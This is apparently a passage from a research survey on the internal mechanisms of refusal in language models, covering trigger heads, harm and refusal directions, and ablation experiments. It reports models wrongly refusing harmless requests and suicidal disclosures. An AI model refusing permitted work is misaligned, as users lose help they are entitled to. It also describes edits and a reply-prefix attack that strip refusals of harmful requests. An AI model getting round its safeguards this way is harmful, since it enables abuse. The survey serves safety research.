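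Reasoning models can also respond by skipping their reasoning. *Steering the CensorShip* (2025) found a "thought suppression" direction in a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and steering against it made normal reasoning more likely. The measure was the probability of a single next token, so the direction may lie close to the output.

### The search for a trigger head

*How Alignment Routes* looks for the components that turn detection into refusal. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 attention heads, and Frank used four methods to narrow them down:

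1. **Output attribution.** The residual stream is the sum of what each component writes, so Frank calculated how strongly each head's contribution favored refusal words over the first word of a normal answer. Heads in layers 22 and 23 dominated. Head 17 in layer 17 ranked below 150th.
2. **Directional intervention.** Frank reversed and enlarged the part of one head's output that lay along the political direction, then measured whether a normal answer became more likely. A head in layer 22 had the largest effect, and the layer-17 head came sixth.
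3. **Interchange.** For ten candidates, Frank swapped the head's activations between a sensitive prompt and its control. The layer-17 head had the strongest combined effect in the two directions.
4. **Knockout.** Frank set the layer-17 head's output to zero and recalculated the attribution of six later heads. Five weakened, by between 5 and 26 percent, and one became about 10 percent stronger.

Frank calls the layer-17 head a gate, or trigger, and the later heads amplifiers. The trigger attends to the politically relevant word on sensitive prompts and to punctuation on control prompts. The amplifiers attend mostly to formatting and position. Output attribution alone would have missed the trigger, because a trigger can matter without having much direct effect on the output.

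The interchange scores use the model's own answer to the control prompt. Let ℓ be the average negative log-probability per token of that answer, so that a higher ℓ means a less likely answer. With *s* for the sensitive prompt and *c* for the control,

necessity = [ℓ(s) − ℓ(s with the head's activations from c)] / [ℓ(s) − ℓ(c)]

sufficiency = [ℓ(c with the head's activations from s) − ℓ(c)] / [ℓ(s) − ℓ(c)]

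Qwen's trigger scored 1.1 percent for necessity and 0.3 percent for sufficiency. For example, if ℓ were 3 on the sensitive prompt and 1 on the control, swapping in the control activations would lower ℓ from 3 to 2.978, leaving nearly 99 percent of the difference between the prompts. The effect is small but unlikely to be chance, since none of 10,000 random sign reversals produced a combined score as high.

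Frank repeated the search in Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B with harmful requests instead of political ones:

| Model | Trigger candidate | Necessity | Later heads weakened by knockout | Size of weakening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Layer 17, head 17 | 1.1% | 5 of 6 | 5–26% |
| Phi-4-mini | Layer 13, head 7 | 3.4% | 3 of 5 | 6–16% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Layer 13, head 2 | 8.4% | 2 of 3 | At most 10% |

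In Phi, the strongest amplifier by one earlier measure became slightly stronger after the knockout. Gemma's comparison originally included two more heads from layers before the trigger. The knockout could not have reached these heads, but their measured attribution still changed slightly because the calculation depends on a final rescaling of the whole residual stream. The same effect could also account for a little of the weakening in later heads.

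A control in Qwen suggests that rescaling and general disturbance aren't the whole explanation. Across 20 pairs of prompts, knocking out the trigger weakened the later heads by an average of 10.5 percent. Knocking out each of ten random heads at similar depths weakened them by an average of 3.9 percent, and by 7.7 percent at most.

It is less clear that the trigger carries a policy decision. The interchange scores measure how likely the model is to give the control answer, which for a political pair concerns another country. Suppose a head only passed later layers the information that the question was about Tiananmen. Replacing its activations with those from the Berlin Wall prompt would make an answer about Berlin more likely, so the head would score as necessary even if it played no part in censorship. The trigger's attention to the political word is equally consistent with this explanation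 and Frank's. A control answer about the same event, such as a factual account of Tiananmen, would distinguish the two explanations.

Attention heads are only part of the mechanism. In Qwen, the MLPs contributed about 23 percent of the direct output signal across the 120 political pairs and about 61 percent on prompts about a single topic. When Frank measured interchange by its effect on the political direction, the leading MLP layers had larger effects than the trigger.

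### What happened to the refusals

The more important test is whether these heads change what the model does. In an automated screen of 30 harmful requests, Phi-4-mini refused all 30 after Frank ablated its trigger head. An intervention on 26 heads left 18 refusals. Frank later had people score a sample of replies without knowing which edit had produced them:

| Heads edited in Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 33 |
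|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| Trigger only | 32 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| Mixed group of 26 heads | 14 |

Editing the single head therefore had little or no measurable effect on refusal, while editing the groups had a large one. The ten-head group worked better than the 26-head group, so the choice of heads seems to matter more than their number. However, there was no control with an equally large group of random heads, so general damage to the model could have caused the effect. In Gemma, editing all the selected bands of heads reduced refusals only from 30 to 29 out of 30, even though its trigger had the highest necessity score of the three.

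In larger models, single heads mattered even less. The strongest effect of editing one head was about 8 times weaker in Gemma-2-9B than in Gemma-2-2B, and about 17 times weaker in Phi-4 than in Phi-4-mini. The candidate triggers also appeared later in the network. In Qwen2.5-72B, the candidate was 99 percent of the way through, which leaves almost no layers after it for amplifiers. The prompt set affected which candidate the search found. In Llama-3.2-3B, the candidate moved from layer 13 to layer 27 when Frank increased the number of prompt pairs from 16 to 120.

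Frank also checked whether the internal signal predicted refusal on individual prompts. Across 96 edited runs of Phi-4-mini, the change along a direction from control to sensitive prompts correlated with refusal at 0.43. Once Frank accounted for which heads had been edited, the correlation was −0.09, indistinguishable from zero. This estimate is imprecise because most of the edits had nearly the same outcome on every prompt. Still, it gives no sign that the direction determines which requests the model refuses.

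## What the refusal decision reads in OLMo-3 and three other models

Frank searched a model's components for one that triggers refusal. Reblitz-Richardson started instead from the content of the request, replacing part of one request's representation with the matching part from another and measuring whether the refusal signal changed. If it did, Reblitz-Richardson says the refusal decision "reads" the variable whose value was replaced.

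Most of the work uses OLMo-3-7B, a chat model from the research institute Ai2. Its refusals might depend on moral content in general, including fairness and honesty, or only on whether a request looks harmful. To distinguish these possibilities, the work compares refusal with moral judgment. If replacing some moral content changes the model's verdicts on right and wrong but not its refusal signal, the content was available to the model, but the refusal decision didn't use it.

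### The directions and the request pairs

Reblitz-Richardson computed all the directions by difference-in-means, at layer 16 of 32:

| Variable | Contrast | Where measured |
|---|---|---|
| Moral subspace | Morally loaded and neutral texts | Averaged over the text |
| Harm direction | Harmful and harmless versions of a request | Instruction token |
| Refusal direction | Refused and accepted requests | Decision token |
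| Judgment direction | Approving and disapproving verdicts | Decision token |

The decision token is the template token just before the reply. The moral subspace contains every combination of three directions: one from short moral stories, one from fables, and one from ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday moral judgments. In a typical contrast, one driver stops to help a fallen cyclist and another slows down behind a cyclist.

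The two requests in each pair share a subject and much of their wording. For example, one is for help embezzling from an employer, and the other is for help managing the employer's money honestly. This removes most of the difference in topic that complicated the original refusal direction, although words such as "honestly" can still differ systematically between the harmful and harmless requests.

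The moral and refusal directions also formed at different times. In checkpoints released from throughout OLMo-3's training, the moral subspace had reached its final pretraining form (a cosine of 0.999) before chat training began. Chat training then rotated it to a cosine of 0.757 with the earlier version. The refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its base-model counterpart. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that chat training largely built the refusal signal from scratch. That is plausible, but the comparison favors the moral subspace because it comes from ordinary text, while the refusal direction comes from a template token where the base model had not yet learned to answer as an assistant.

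### Why a low projection proves little

The refusal direction's projection on the moral subspace is only 0.14, where 1 would mean that it lay entirely inside. This looks like evidence that refusal ignores moral content, but the decision token's few independent dimensions make such scores hard to interpret. The participation ratio estimates how many there are:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance of the activations along one principal axis. If 15 axes had equal variance and the rest had none, PR would be 15. The measured PR was 14.7 in OLMo-3, 8.6 in Qwen2.5-7B, 10.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and 12.8 in GPT-OSS-20B.

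When activations use *n* dimensions equally, a random direction typically has a projection of √(k/n) onto a *k*-dimensional subspace. For three moral directions, this is about 0.03 in the full residual stream (√(3/4096)) but about 0.45 at OLMo-3's decision token (√(3/14.7)), where activations effectively use only 14.7 dimensions. The moral directions' own scores at that token, 0.40 to 0.47, are no better than chance, so we can't conclude from a low score that the refusal direction contains no moral content.

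The projection also compares directions from different tokens. Attention heads have to carry moral content from the request to the decision token, and they can write it there along a new direction. Moral content could then determine every refusal even if the projection were zero.

The refusal and judgment directions come from the same token, so comparing them avoids this problem. Their cosine was 0.10 in OLMo-3, 0.08 in Llama and 0.32 in Qwen. The two directions are distinct, but no further apart than unrelated directions would be. In 15 dimensions, about three in ten random pairs would have a cosine smaller than 0.10 in absolute size. Reblitz-Richardson interprets the OLMo-3 and Llama values as active separation because they fall well below 0.41 and 0.51, the levels that only 5 percent of random pairs exceed, but most random pairs fall below those levels too.

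### The nested interchange sweep

The causal test patches activations from one request into the run on its twin and measures the change in the projection on the refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson first patched everything, then repeated the patch with only the top *k* directions of a moral subspace:

transfer = change from the restricted patch / change from the full patch

A transfer of 1 would mean that those *k* directions account for the whole effect. Each larger subspace contains the smaller ones. The subspaces come from the directions along which moral and neutral texts differ most, so they are not the same as the three-direction subspace described above.

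| Directions patched | Refusal transfer | 95% interval | Judgment transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | −0.01 to 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.14 to 0.48 | 0.46 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.11 to 0.40 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.24 | 0.13 to 0.41 | 0.66 |

Judgment transfer kept rising as the subspace grew, while refusal transfer stopped rising after three directions. Refusal transfer can fall slightly because an added direction may push the signal the other way. Patching the harm direction alone gave a refusal transfer of 0.33, and patching random directions gave almost none. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo-3's refusal decision reads little moral content besides harm, while its moral judgment reads much more.

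The refusal figures combine 23 original pairs of requests with 19 new ones. The new pairs showed a similar plateau but were too few to be conclusive on their own. The judgment figures come from a separate set of pairs that was the same in both runs, so the replication did not test them on new pairs. The main text is therefore misleading when it describes both results as coming from the same patches.

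The difference between the two curves is also uncertain. Reblitz-Richardson reports an interval for it only for a restricted patch as a share of the full one. On that measure, judgment exceeded refusal by 0.21, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.39, and resolving the difference would take about 140 pairs. The refusal interval at 16 directions excludes 0.66, but that comparison treats the judgment figure as exact. At three directions, the refusal interval includes the judgment figure. The conclusion has also changed before. Reblitz-Richardson records in a companion note on methods that results from 11 pairs had suggested that refusal depended on features entirely outside the moral subspace.

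It is also unclear how much of what the 16 directions encode is moral. Reblitz-Richardson points out that they contain 99 percent of the average difference between moral and neutral texts, but the first direction alone contains 97 percent, and patching it changed almost nothing. The rise in judgment transfer came from the other 15, which add only two percentage points of that difference. Those 15 might encode the subject matter of particular stories, or moral distinctions that cancel out in the average.

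The second possibility has some support. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that base models represent six kinds of moral concern, such as care and loyalty, along distinct directions. Those directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of nonmoral concepts. However, the experiment did not rule out that what they share is emotional intensity.

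### How much of the refusal signal is harm

With 16 moral directions, refusal transfer was 0.24, so 76 percent of the information that changed the refusal signal lay outside the subspace. Some of that information must be about harm, because the harm direction alone transferred 0.33, more than all 16 moral directions together. The other two thirds of the effect could come from a richer representation of harm, the wording of the requests or something else that differed between the twins.

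The harm direction also has an advantage in this comparison because it comes from the same kind of request pairs as the test. It will include anything that consistently distinguishes harmful requests from their twins. The moral directions come from stories and statements, so they have to generalize to requests.

The separate patches on the original 23 pairs give a more detailed picture:

| Part replaced | Change in refusal projection | Share of full effect |
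|---|---|---|
| Everything | −0.0833 | 100% |
| Everything outside the moral subspace | −0.0636 | 76% |
| Moral subspace (three directions) | −0.0282 | 34% |
| Harm direction | −0.0261 | 31% |
| Moral subspace without harm | −0.0133 | 16% |
| Three random directions | −0.0005 | 1% |

Removing harm from the moral subspace left a change of −0.0133, nearly half of the subspace's effect. Reblitz-Richardson attributes nearly all of that effect to harm, because the harm direction had almost the same effect as the subspace. If that were right and the effects added up, only about −0.002 would have remained. The harm direction lies partly outside the moral subspace, so some of its effect must come from there, and the similar totals don't show that the two patches changed the same thing. The remaining change is smaller than the 0.0238 the experiment could reliably detect, although its interval excludes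 zero.

The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the refusal decision depends on harm than that it depends on harm alone. Reblitz-Richardson also found no single component that passes information about harm along. The attention head that contributed most to the refusal signal accounted for 11.7 percent of the heads' specific contribution, and it took 67 heads to reach 80 percent. None of the top ten heads simply copied the harm direction.

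All these figures measure an internal projection, and OLMo-3 seldom refused the kind of request that would connect that projection to behavior. On a five-level scale of similarly worded requests, from planning a budget to laundering money, it refused no more than 17 percent at any level. Reblitz-Richardson argues that a model responding to surface signs of harm would behave this way. The low refusal rate also means that the change in projection may rarely decide whether the model refuses.

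### An ablation that raised refusals

OLMo-3 refuses other requests more often. In an appendix, Reblitz-Richardson used 100 harmful requests, 62 of which the model normally refused, and removed one direction at a time from the output of layer 16 at every token position.

| Direction removed | Refusals | Changed to refusal | Changed to compliance | Judgment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | | | 0.742 |
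| Refusal | 78 | 33 | 17 | 0.750 |
| Moral judgment | 74 | 12 | 0 | 0.758 |
| Assistant persona | 63 | 1 | 0 | 0.725 |
| Each of five random directions | 62 | 0 | 0 | 0.733–0.750 |

Removing the refusal direction made the model refuse more. This seems to contradict the main text, where editing the weights ended refusals. Another appendix reports that the weight edit lowered refusals from 57.5 percent to zero on the same set of harmful requests. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the discrepancy to the difference between the two interventions and bases the claims about removing refusal on the weight edit.

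After an edit at layer 16, later layers can write the refusal signal again. The standard method of Arditi and colleagues prevents this by ablating at every layer. But Reblitz-Richardson describes the weight edit as also applying at a single layer, layer 19. If so, the weight edit left in place what earlier layers had written, and later layers restoring the signal can't fully explain why one edit worked and the other did not. The difference in layer may also matter.

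Rewriting also doesn't explain why refusals rose. The model refused 33 of the 38 requests it had previously accepted, but accepted only 17 of the 62 it had refused. Its new replies were coherent, so it had not simply broken down. One possible reason is that zero is not a neutral value. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats setting a component to zero as a dose of a particular size, which can fall outside the component's normal range. If accepted requests normally have a negative projection on OLMo-3's refusal direction, setting that projection to zero pushes them toward refusal. Replacing the component with its average on harmless requests would test this.

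In the random rows, removing any of the five directions changed no decisions. This shows only that the procedure itself doesn't alter the answers, because removing a random direction hardly changes the activations. Leung's random control has the same weakness. The persona direction, which separates text in the assistant's voice from neutral text, is a better control because it represents something real. But removing it may also have changed the activations less than removing the refusal direction did.

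One result complicates the claim that refusal doesn't use moral judgment. Removing the judgment direction turned 12 acceptances into refusals and no refusals into acceptances, which raised the refusal rate by 12 percentage points, with an interval from 6 to 19. The direction might carry approval that normally holds refusal back, or something else close to the refusal signal. Reblitz-Richardson leaves this open and suggests checking whether the 12 requests were already close to being refused.

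### Llama and Qwen

Repeating the interchange in other models gave different results. The refusal and judgment columns are for patches restricted to moral directions:

| Model and layer | Harm direction only | Refusal transfer | Judgment transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3, layer 16 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| OLMo-3, layer 12 | | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 12 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 14 | 0.38 | 0.54 | about 0.66 |

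In Llama, moral directions accounted for most of the effect on refusal, about as much as they did for judgment. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that Llama's refusals depend on broad moral content. The harm direction accounted for more of the effect than it did in OLMo-3, but still 0.26 less than the moral directions did.

Reblitz-Richardson tested whether a wider representation of harm, built from four directions, would close that gap. It captured about 21 percent of the moral content that drove Llama's refusals, while four directions for positive and negative sentiment captured about 24 percent. This is evidence against the moral directions representing only harm, but it doesn't identify what else they represent.

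The results depend heavily on the layer. Llama's refusal signal responded when Reblitz-Richardson removed harmful content at layers 8, 12 and 14, but not at layer 16, apparently because the refusal decision had already formed by then. The comparison therefore uses layer 12. At that layer, however, OLMo-3's gap between judgment and refusal shrinks from 0.42 to 0.10. Reblitz-Richardson still classifies OLMo-3 as reading harm, yet counts Qwen's gap of 0.12 (interval −0.04 to 0.25, 19 pairs) as unresolved. Qwen's refusal transfer does seem to exceed the harm-only level, so its refusal decision is unlikely to read only one harm direction.

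Ablating the direction from Llama's weights lowered its refusals of harmful requests from 90 to 47.5 percent and its accuracy on 48 moral choices from 0.75 to 0.604. Random edits of the same size left accuracy at about 0.747. At half strength, the ablation lowered accuracy by 0.083 but did not change refusals. Removing a direction that carried only the decision to refuse should have lowered refusals without changing moral judgment. In OLMo-3 and Qwen, the ablation ended refusals and changed moral judgment no more than random edits did.

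Reblitz-Richardson attributes Llama's loss of accuracy to its broad moral reading, but harm information mixed into the edited direction could also explain it. The edit used a direction from layer 13, and Chua and colleagues found that Llama's harmfulness and refusal directions overlap most around layer 12. The edits to the other two models used relatively deeper layers. Repeating Llama's edit with a direction from a later layer, where harmfulness and refusal separate, would show whether the damage to judgment comes from the model or from the choice of layer.

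### GPT-OSS and the role of reasoning

There is no interchange result for GPT-OSS-20B, the reasoning model. While the model reasoned, its refusal direction had a cosine of 0.49 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the direction for moral content unrelated to harm. Refusal could depend on harm, or the refusal and harm directions could both reflect something else in the reasoning. Ablation didn't settle the question, because no single direction removed refusal cleanly. Ablating a direction from the end of the prompt ended 4 percent of refusals, and ablating one averaged over the reasoning ended 88 percent, but only by making the output incoherent.

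Changing the reasoning itself did change the decision. Reblitz-Richardson started the model's reasoning with an argument that a harmless request was dangerous, and the model refused in all seven cases. Arguments that a harmful request was innocent made it comply in six of ten cases, and in five when repeated. But the example arguments also state what the model should do, such as decline or answer helpfully, so they could have changed the model's assessment of harm or supplied the decision directly.

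*A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* offers causal evidence that the two variables differ in the larger GPT-OSS-120B. Steering along a harmfulness direction shifted the model smoothly, while steering along a refusal direction made it deliberate endlessly. This doesn't show whether the refusal signal depends on harmfulness, and the smaller model may behave differently.

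### Differences from chat training

The four models differ in base weights, size and chat training, so comparing them can't show why their refusals seem to depend on different information. A later study, *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), suggests that chat training can matter a great deal. It compared what models judged to be right with what they did when placed in the same situation under pressure. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct acted against its own judgment more often when it had an incentive to. Ai2's Tulu 3, trained from the same Llama base weights, showed no detectable effect of the incentive.

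The study also tested whether OLMo-3's choices of action depend on harm, as its refusals seem to. In about one in five of the scenarios selected for analysis, the model took an action it had judged wrong. If its choices depended on harm, these contradictions should have been rarest when the action would hurt someone else. They were not, but the test could have missed any difference smaller than about 40 percentage points. Running the interchange sweep on Tulu 3 and Meta's Llama would be more informative because it would show whether two models with the same pretraining can base their refusals on different information.

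## Alarming wording, user intent and the refusal of harmless requests

The requests that Reblitz-Richardson compared differed in more than harm. A request for help embezzling money is more harmful than its honest counterpart, but it also contains more alarming words and suggests worse intent. Any of these three factors could lead a model to refuse. Researchers can separate their effects only with requests in which some factors favor refusal and others don't, and the harmless requests that models wrongly refuse are a good source.

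| Request | Alarming words | Harmful | Apparent purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to kill a Python process | Yes | No | Innocent |
| How to commit insider trading | Few | Yes | Bad |
| How to get into your own locked phone | Few | No | Innocent |
| How to get into an ex-partner's locked phone | Few | Yes | Bad |

The first two requests separate wording from harm. Purpose is harder to separate from harm because someone with a bad purpose will usually do more damage with the answer, so the two phone requests differ in both.

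The models Zhao and colleagues studied apparently refused some harmless requests without first representing them as harmful, so something else may have triggered those refusals.

### Harm or alarming words

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, sorted existing prompts into four groups of 120 by whether they were harmful and whether they sounded alarming. Harmful prompts were judged alarming or not by a fixed list of trigger words. A probe trained on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts then scored, from 0 to 1, how harmful each request was as represented in Qwen2.5-1.5B.

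| Prompts | Refused | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming | 100% | 0.983 |
| Harmful, not alarming | 100% | 0.982 |
| Harmless, alarming | 59% | 0.225 |
| Harmless, not alarming | 8% | 0.035 |

Kwon concludes that refusal depends mainly on harm and secondarily on wording. The comparison between the harmful groups is weak evidence for this, because the model refused every harmful request, so alarming words could not have raised the rate. Kwon therefore repeated the experiment with SmolLM2, which refuses less often. SmolLM2 refused 66 percent of harmful requests with alarming words, 59 percent of harmful requests without them, and 12 percent of harmless requests with them. If each group again had 120 prompts, the 7-point gap between the harmful groups could easily be chance.

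Kwon describes the comparison as stripping the trigger words, but the two harmful groups contained different requests. The word list also missed some alarming language, so a request about how best to destroy the boss's car counted as not alarming.

Among harmless requests, the refusal rate rose from 8 percent for those with ordinary wording to 59 percent for those with alarming wording. The harm score stayed low, which suggests that wording can cause refusals without much perceived harm. But the alarming requests all came from XSTest and the others from Alpaca, so other differences between the datasets may have affected the refusal rates. The probe was also tuned to AdvBench's phrasing and gave XSTest's unsafe requests an average harm score of only 0.49. The alarming but harmless requests scored nearly half that, so perceived harm may have contributed to their refusal.

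Kwon had earlier found a cosine of about 0.1 between a harm direction and a refusal direction on XSTest and concluded that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm. Kwon retracted that conclusion because of the four-group experiment. In XSTest, most mismatches between harm and refusal are refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming, so a refusal direction found there partly encodes alarming wording. In the four groups, the refusal direction had a cosine of 0.34 with the harm direction and 0.13 with the wording direction. The retraction doesn't overturn the low cosine in Llama 2, which was measured at different tokens and which steering also supported.

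### The effect of single words

In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless requests that a model refused and replaced one word with a synonym that had no association with harm. Across eight models of up to 27 billion parameters, the refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points. Because the requests kept their meaning, this is better evidence that wording affects refusals than a comparison between datasets would be.

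To find out what such words change inside a model, they appended 24 alarming words to each of 96 prompts and compared each with a neutral word, such as "garden" for "bomb". For prompt *p* and word *w*, let D be the activation with the alarming word minus the activation with the neutral one, just before the reply. They split this difference into four parts:

D(p, w) = μ + A(p) + B(w) + I(p, w)

Here μ is the average shift over all prompts and words, A depends on the prompt, B depends on the word, and I is the remainder specific to each combination of prompt and word. In the most closely studied model, μ accounted for 30 percent of the squared length and B for 15 percent, so different alarming words move the activations in much the same way.

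Steering confirmed that this shift affects refusal. Subtracting 1.5μ from prompts that ended in an alarming word lowered refusals by 9 to 28 points, and adding it to the original prompts raised them by 4 to 39 points. Random vectors of equal size changed refusals by at most 2 points.

The shared shift seems to form after the model reads the word. At the word's own token, the difference was mostly specific to that word and barely predicted refusal. But the tokens just before the reply also carry the refusal signal, so μ may largely be the ordinary refusal direction. Reply inversion along μ would show whether μ also makes a model judge requests as more harmful.

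An added word can also change how the model interprets the request. Zhang and colleagues appended ten strongly alarming words to harmless prompts, and in 98.6 percent of the resulting refusals, the model treated the word as part of what the user wanted. In those cases, the word may have caused the refusal by making the model perceive the request as more harmful.

Harmless phrases can trigger refusals too. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) trace this to safety training, which pairs a refusal with everything in a harmful example, including phrases such as "Can you help me". They rewrote harmful training requests to keep only the harmless parts, changing, for example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents into one to retrieve documents legally. After safety training on a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, a Llama-3 model refused 71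 percent of the rewritten requests and 45 percent of versions that resembled the originals less.

These refusals extended beyond the leftover phrases. When the harmless training examples came from Alpaca, the model also refused 96 percent of school mathematics questions. Replacing Alpaca with 248 harmless requests built from the leftover phrases cut that to 1 percent and lowered refusals on a set of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests from nearly 100 to 59 percent. The choice of harmless training examples thus strongly affects what a model wrongly refuses.

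### Where wrongly refused prompts lie

Models also refuse harmless tasks that involve disturbing text, such as rating the sentiment of "How to kill a person?". *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* studied these refusals in Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating the general refusal direction lowered the rate of wrongful refusals from 55 to 25 percent and the rate of proper ones from 65 to 20 percent. The direction contributes to both, but removing it reduces proper refusals more.

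In the middle layers, activations grouped mainly by task. Wrongly refused prompts lay near answered prompts for the same task, such as other translations, rather than near refused harmful prompts. The silhouette score, which measures how well groups separate on a scale from −1 to 1, peaked at 0.45 for tasks but at only 0.17 for refused and answered prompts within a task.

A wrongful refusal therefore corresponds to a small shift within one task's group of activations. The direction of this shift, computed by difference-in-means, varied by task. The researchers explain that the model first groups its activations by task, and the difference between refusing and answering appears only afterward, within each group. Steering each task separately eliminated wrongful refusals, but proper refusals still fell from 65 to 30 percent.

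Chance may explain some of the variation between tasks. The main experiment had only 48 wrongful refusals, 28 from translation and 20 from sentiment analysis, so estimates of small shifts are noisy. The other two harmless tasks produced none. If their answered prompts stayed in the comparison set, a direction pooled over all tasks would also encode differences between the tasks themselves, such as translating a sentence versus decoding a cipher.

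In a larger set of twelve tasks, the best single direction captured 47 percent of the wrongful-refusal directions in Llama, compared with 80 percent of the directions for harmful requests. The gap was only 4 points in Qwen2.5-7B and 6 in Gemma-3-4B, so the dependence on task is well supported only in Llama. In Gemma-3-4B, the directions for wrongful and proper refusals had a cosine similarity of 0.90. Joad and colleagues had found 0.10 for a similar comparison in Gemma-2-9B, so these results must depend heavily on the model or the prompts.

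The larger set also shows that alarming words don't determine refusal by themselves. Llama wrongly refused 37 percent of translations and 24 percent of requests to list keywords, but less than 2 percent of requests to label parts of speech or shuffle words. According to the paper, the model could refuse a text under one task and accept it under another.

### Disclosures of suicidal thoughts

People who write about suicidal thoughts use alarming words and may be in real danger, but they usually want support, not help with something harmful. In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models such posts from three datasets. Phi-4-mini failed to engage with 21 to 28 percent of the posts, depending on the dataset, and Llama-3.1-8B with 9.5 to 19 percent. These figures include outright refusals, bare referrals to someone else and generic sympathy.

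The researchers tested whether the general refusal direction caused these refusals by computing it from harmful and harmless instructions unrelated to suicide or self-harm, then ablating it. This nearly eliminated outright refusals of the posts in both models, while ablating a random direction left most refusals unchanged. A direction computed from ordinary harmful requests therefore drives these refusals too.

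Removing it did not improve the replies. The table shows the results for Reddit posts, in samples chosen to include many refusals. A language model flagged each reply that had at least one of 29 problems, such as overlooking the person's distress or giving inaccurate information.

| Model | Condition | Failed to engage | Named the suicide risk | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Unedited | 35.3% | 49.8% | 44.7% |
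| Phi-4-mini | Refusal direction ablated | 18.6% | 38.4% | 71.4% |
| Phi-4-mini | Clinicians' instructions | 1.7% | 100% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Unedited | 34.0% | 73.7% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Refusal direction ablated | 0.3% | 52.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Clinicians' instructions | 0.5% | 100% | 2.8% |

Across the two models and three datasets, ablation increased the share of flagged replies in five of six cases and left it unchanged in the sixth. Instructions developed with clinicians reduced both flagged replies and failures to engage. These instructions directed the model to address the person's safety, which helps explain why every reply named the risk.

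The clinicians' instructions also lowered the projection on the refusal direction. When Goel and colleagues restored it in Phi-4-mini, failures to engage rose from 1.7 to 10.5 percent, but the judge still flagged only 3.7 percent of replies. Most of the improvement therefore did not come from weaker refusal. The experiment was inconclusive in Llama, where random shifts of equal size had effects similar to those of lowering the projection.

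It is still unclear what the direction encodes in these cases. The models may mistake a disclosure for a harmful request, or the posts may activate a refusal signal without that mistake. Ablating the direction made the models less likely to name the suicide risk, as we would expect if they perceived less danger. But refusals can also name the risk, so the drop could also result from fewer refusals.

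One result suggests that recognizing danger is not enough to make a model refuse. Adding labels for the suicidal themes in each Reddit post cut Llama's failures to engage from 12.9 to 1.2 percent, while flagged replies rose from 55.5 to 71.8 percent. But the prompt also told the model to use the labels to guide a supportive reply, so the labels alone may not explain the whole change.

### When the model registers harm but complies

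Kwon also tested the opposite failure, with an attack that leaves the request unchanged and acts on the beginning of the reply. It cut Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusals of harmful requests from 100 to 3 percent. The requests the model now answered had an average harm score of 0.975, and the corresponding scores in three other models were between 0.91 and 0.98. The attack could not have changed these scores, because each model computes its harm reading before the reply begins, so the models complied despite a strong harm reading.

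With a weaker version of the attack, the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. The harm score predicted which requests it refused at 0.63 to 0.72, where 0.5 is chance, while the number of alarming words did not predict refusal. Kwon then looked for a direction that separated the refused harmful requests from the answered ones. The best candidate was nearly orthogonal to the harm direction (cosine 0.06), but it predicted refusal barely better than the harm score did, and steering along it restored few or no refusals. A probe that used the whole activation scored about 0.85, so the decision seems to be spread over several directions in this model.

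To test whether the representation of harm could bring refusals back, Kwon replaced the activation at the start of the attacked reply with the average activation from harmful prompts. Refusals returned to 100 percent at three of the four layers tested and to 97 percent at the other. They returned to exactly the same levels when Kwon instead inserted the average activation from harmless prompts, which can't have restored a harm signal, so the result doesn't show that perceived harm causes refusal. Kwon attributes it to generic disruption. Replacing the whole activation interrupted the attacked reply, whatever the new activation contained, and the model went back to refusing a request that was still harmful.

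Adding only the harm direction during the reply had a smaller but more specific effect. It brought refusals to 48 percent, compared with an average of 14 percent for 24 random directions of equal size. On new prompts, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. This supports a causal path from harm to refusal, although the random directions varied widely and the most effective one brought refusals to 60 percent.

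*SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) examined what happens between a model's internal detection of harm and its reply, using a version of Llama-3-8B that skips some layers to save computation. By layer 16 of 32, a probe could separate harmful from harmless requests with a score of 0.946. Yet 62 of 200 harmful requests still registered as dangerous at layer 20 but received a harmful answer.

Skipping a single later layer turned six refusals into harmful answers and left another 170 refusals unchanged. Running a layer that had been skipped turned one harmful answer into a refusal. The model's behavior can therefore still change after harm becomes readable, but seven reversals are too few to show which layers turn that information into a refusal.

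### The user's purpose

Li and Harris describe their probe as detecting "harmful intent", but a probe for harmful requests can't distinguish what the user means to do from what the request is about. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) has the same problem. It compares a question about making a bomb with one about making a cake to isolate the effect of malicious intent, but the two questions also differ in subject and in how dangerous the answer would be.

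Kwon tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on 24 requests that could serve a good or a bad purpose, each in three versions. In one example, the user wants to get into a locked phone. In the first version, the phone is the user's own and they have forgotten the passcode. In the second, it belongs to an ex-partner whose messages the user wants to read. The third gives no reason. The model refused 8 of the 24 requests when the purpose was innocent, 15 when no purpose was stated and 17 when the purpose was bad.

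The difference in means between innocent and bad purposes gave an intent direction that separated the two with a score of 0.76. When the user gave no reason, the requests the model refused fell on the bad side of this direction in the deeper layers, and those it answered fell on the innocent side. The attack made the model answer all 15 requests it had refused, without changing the intent reading.

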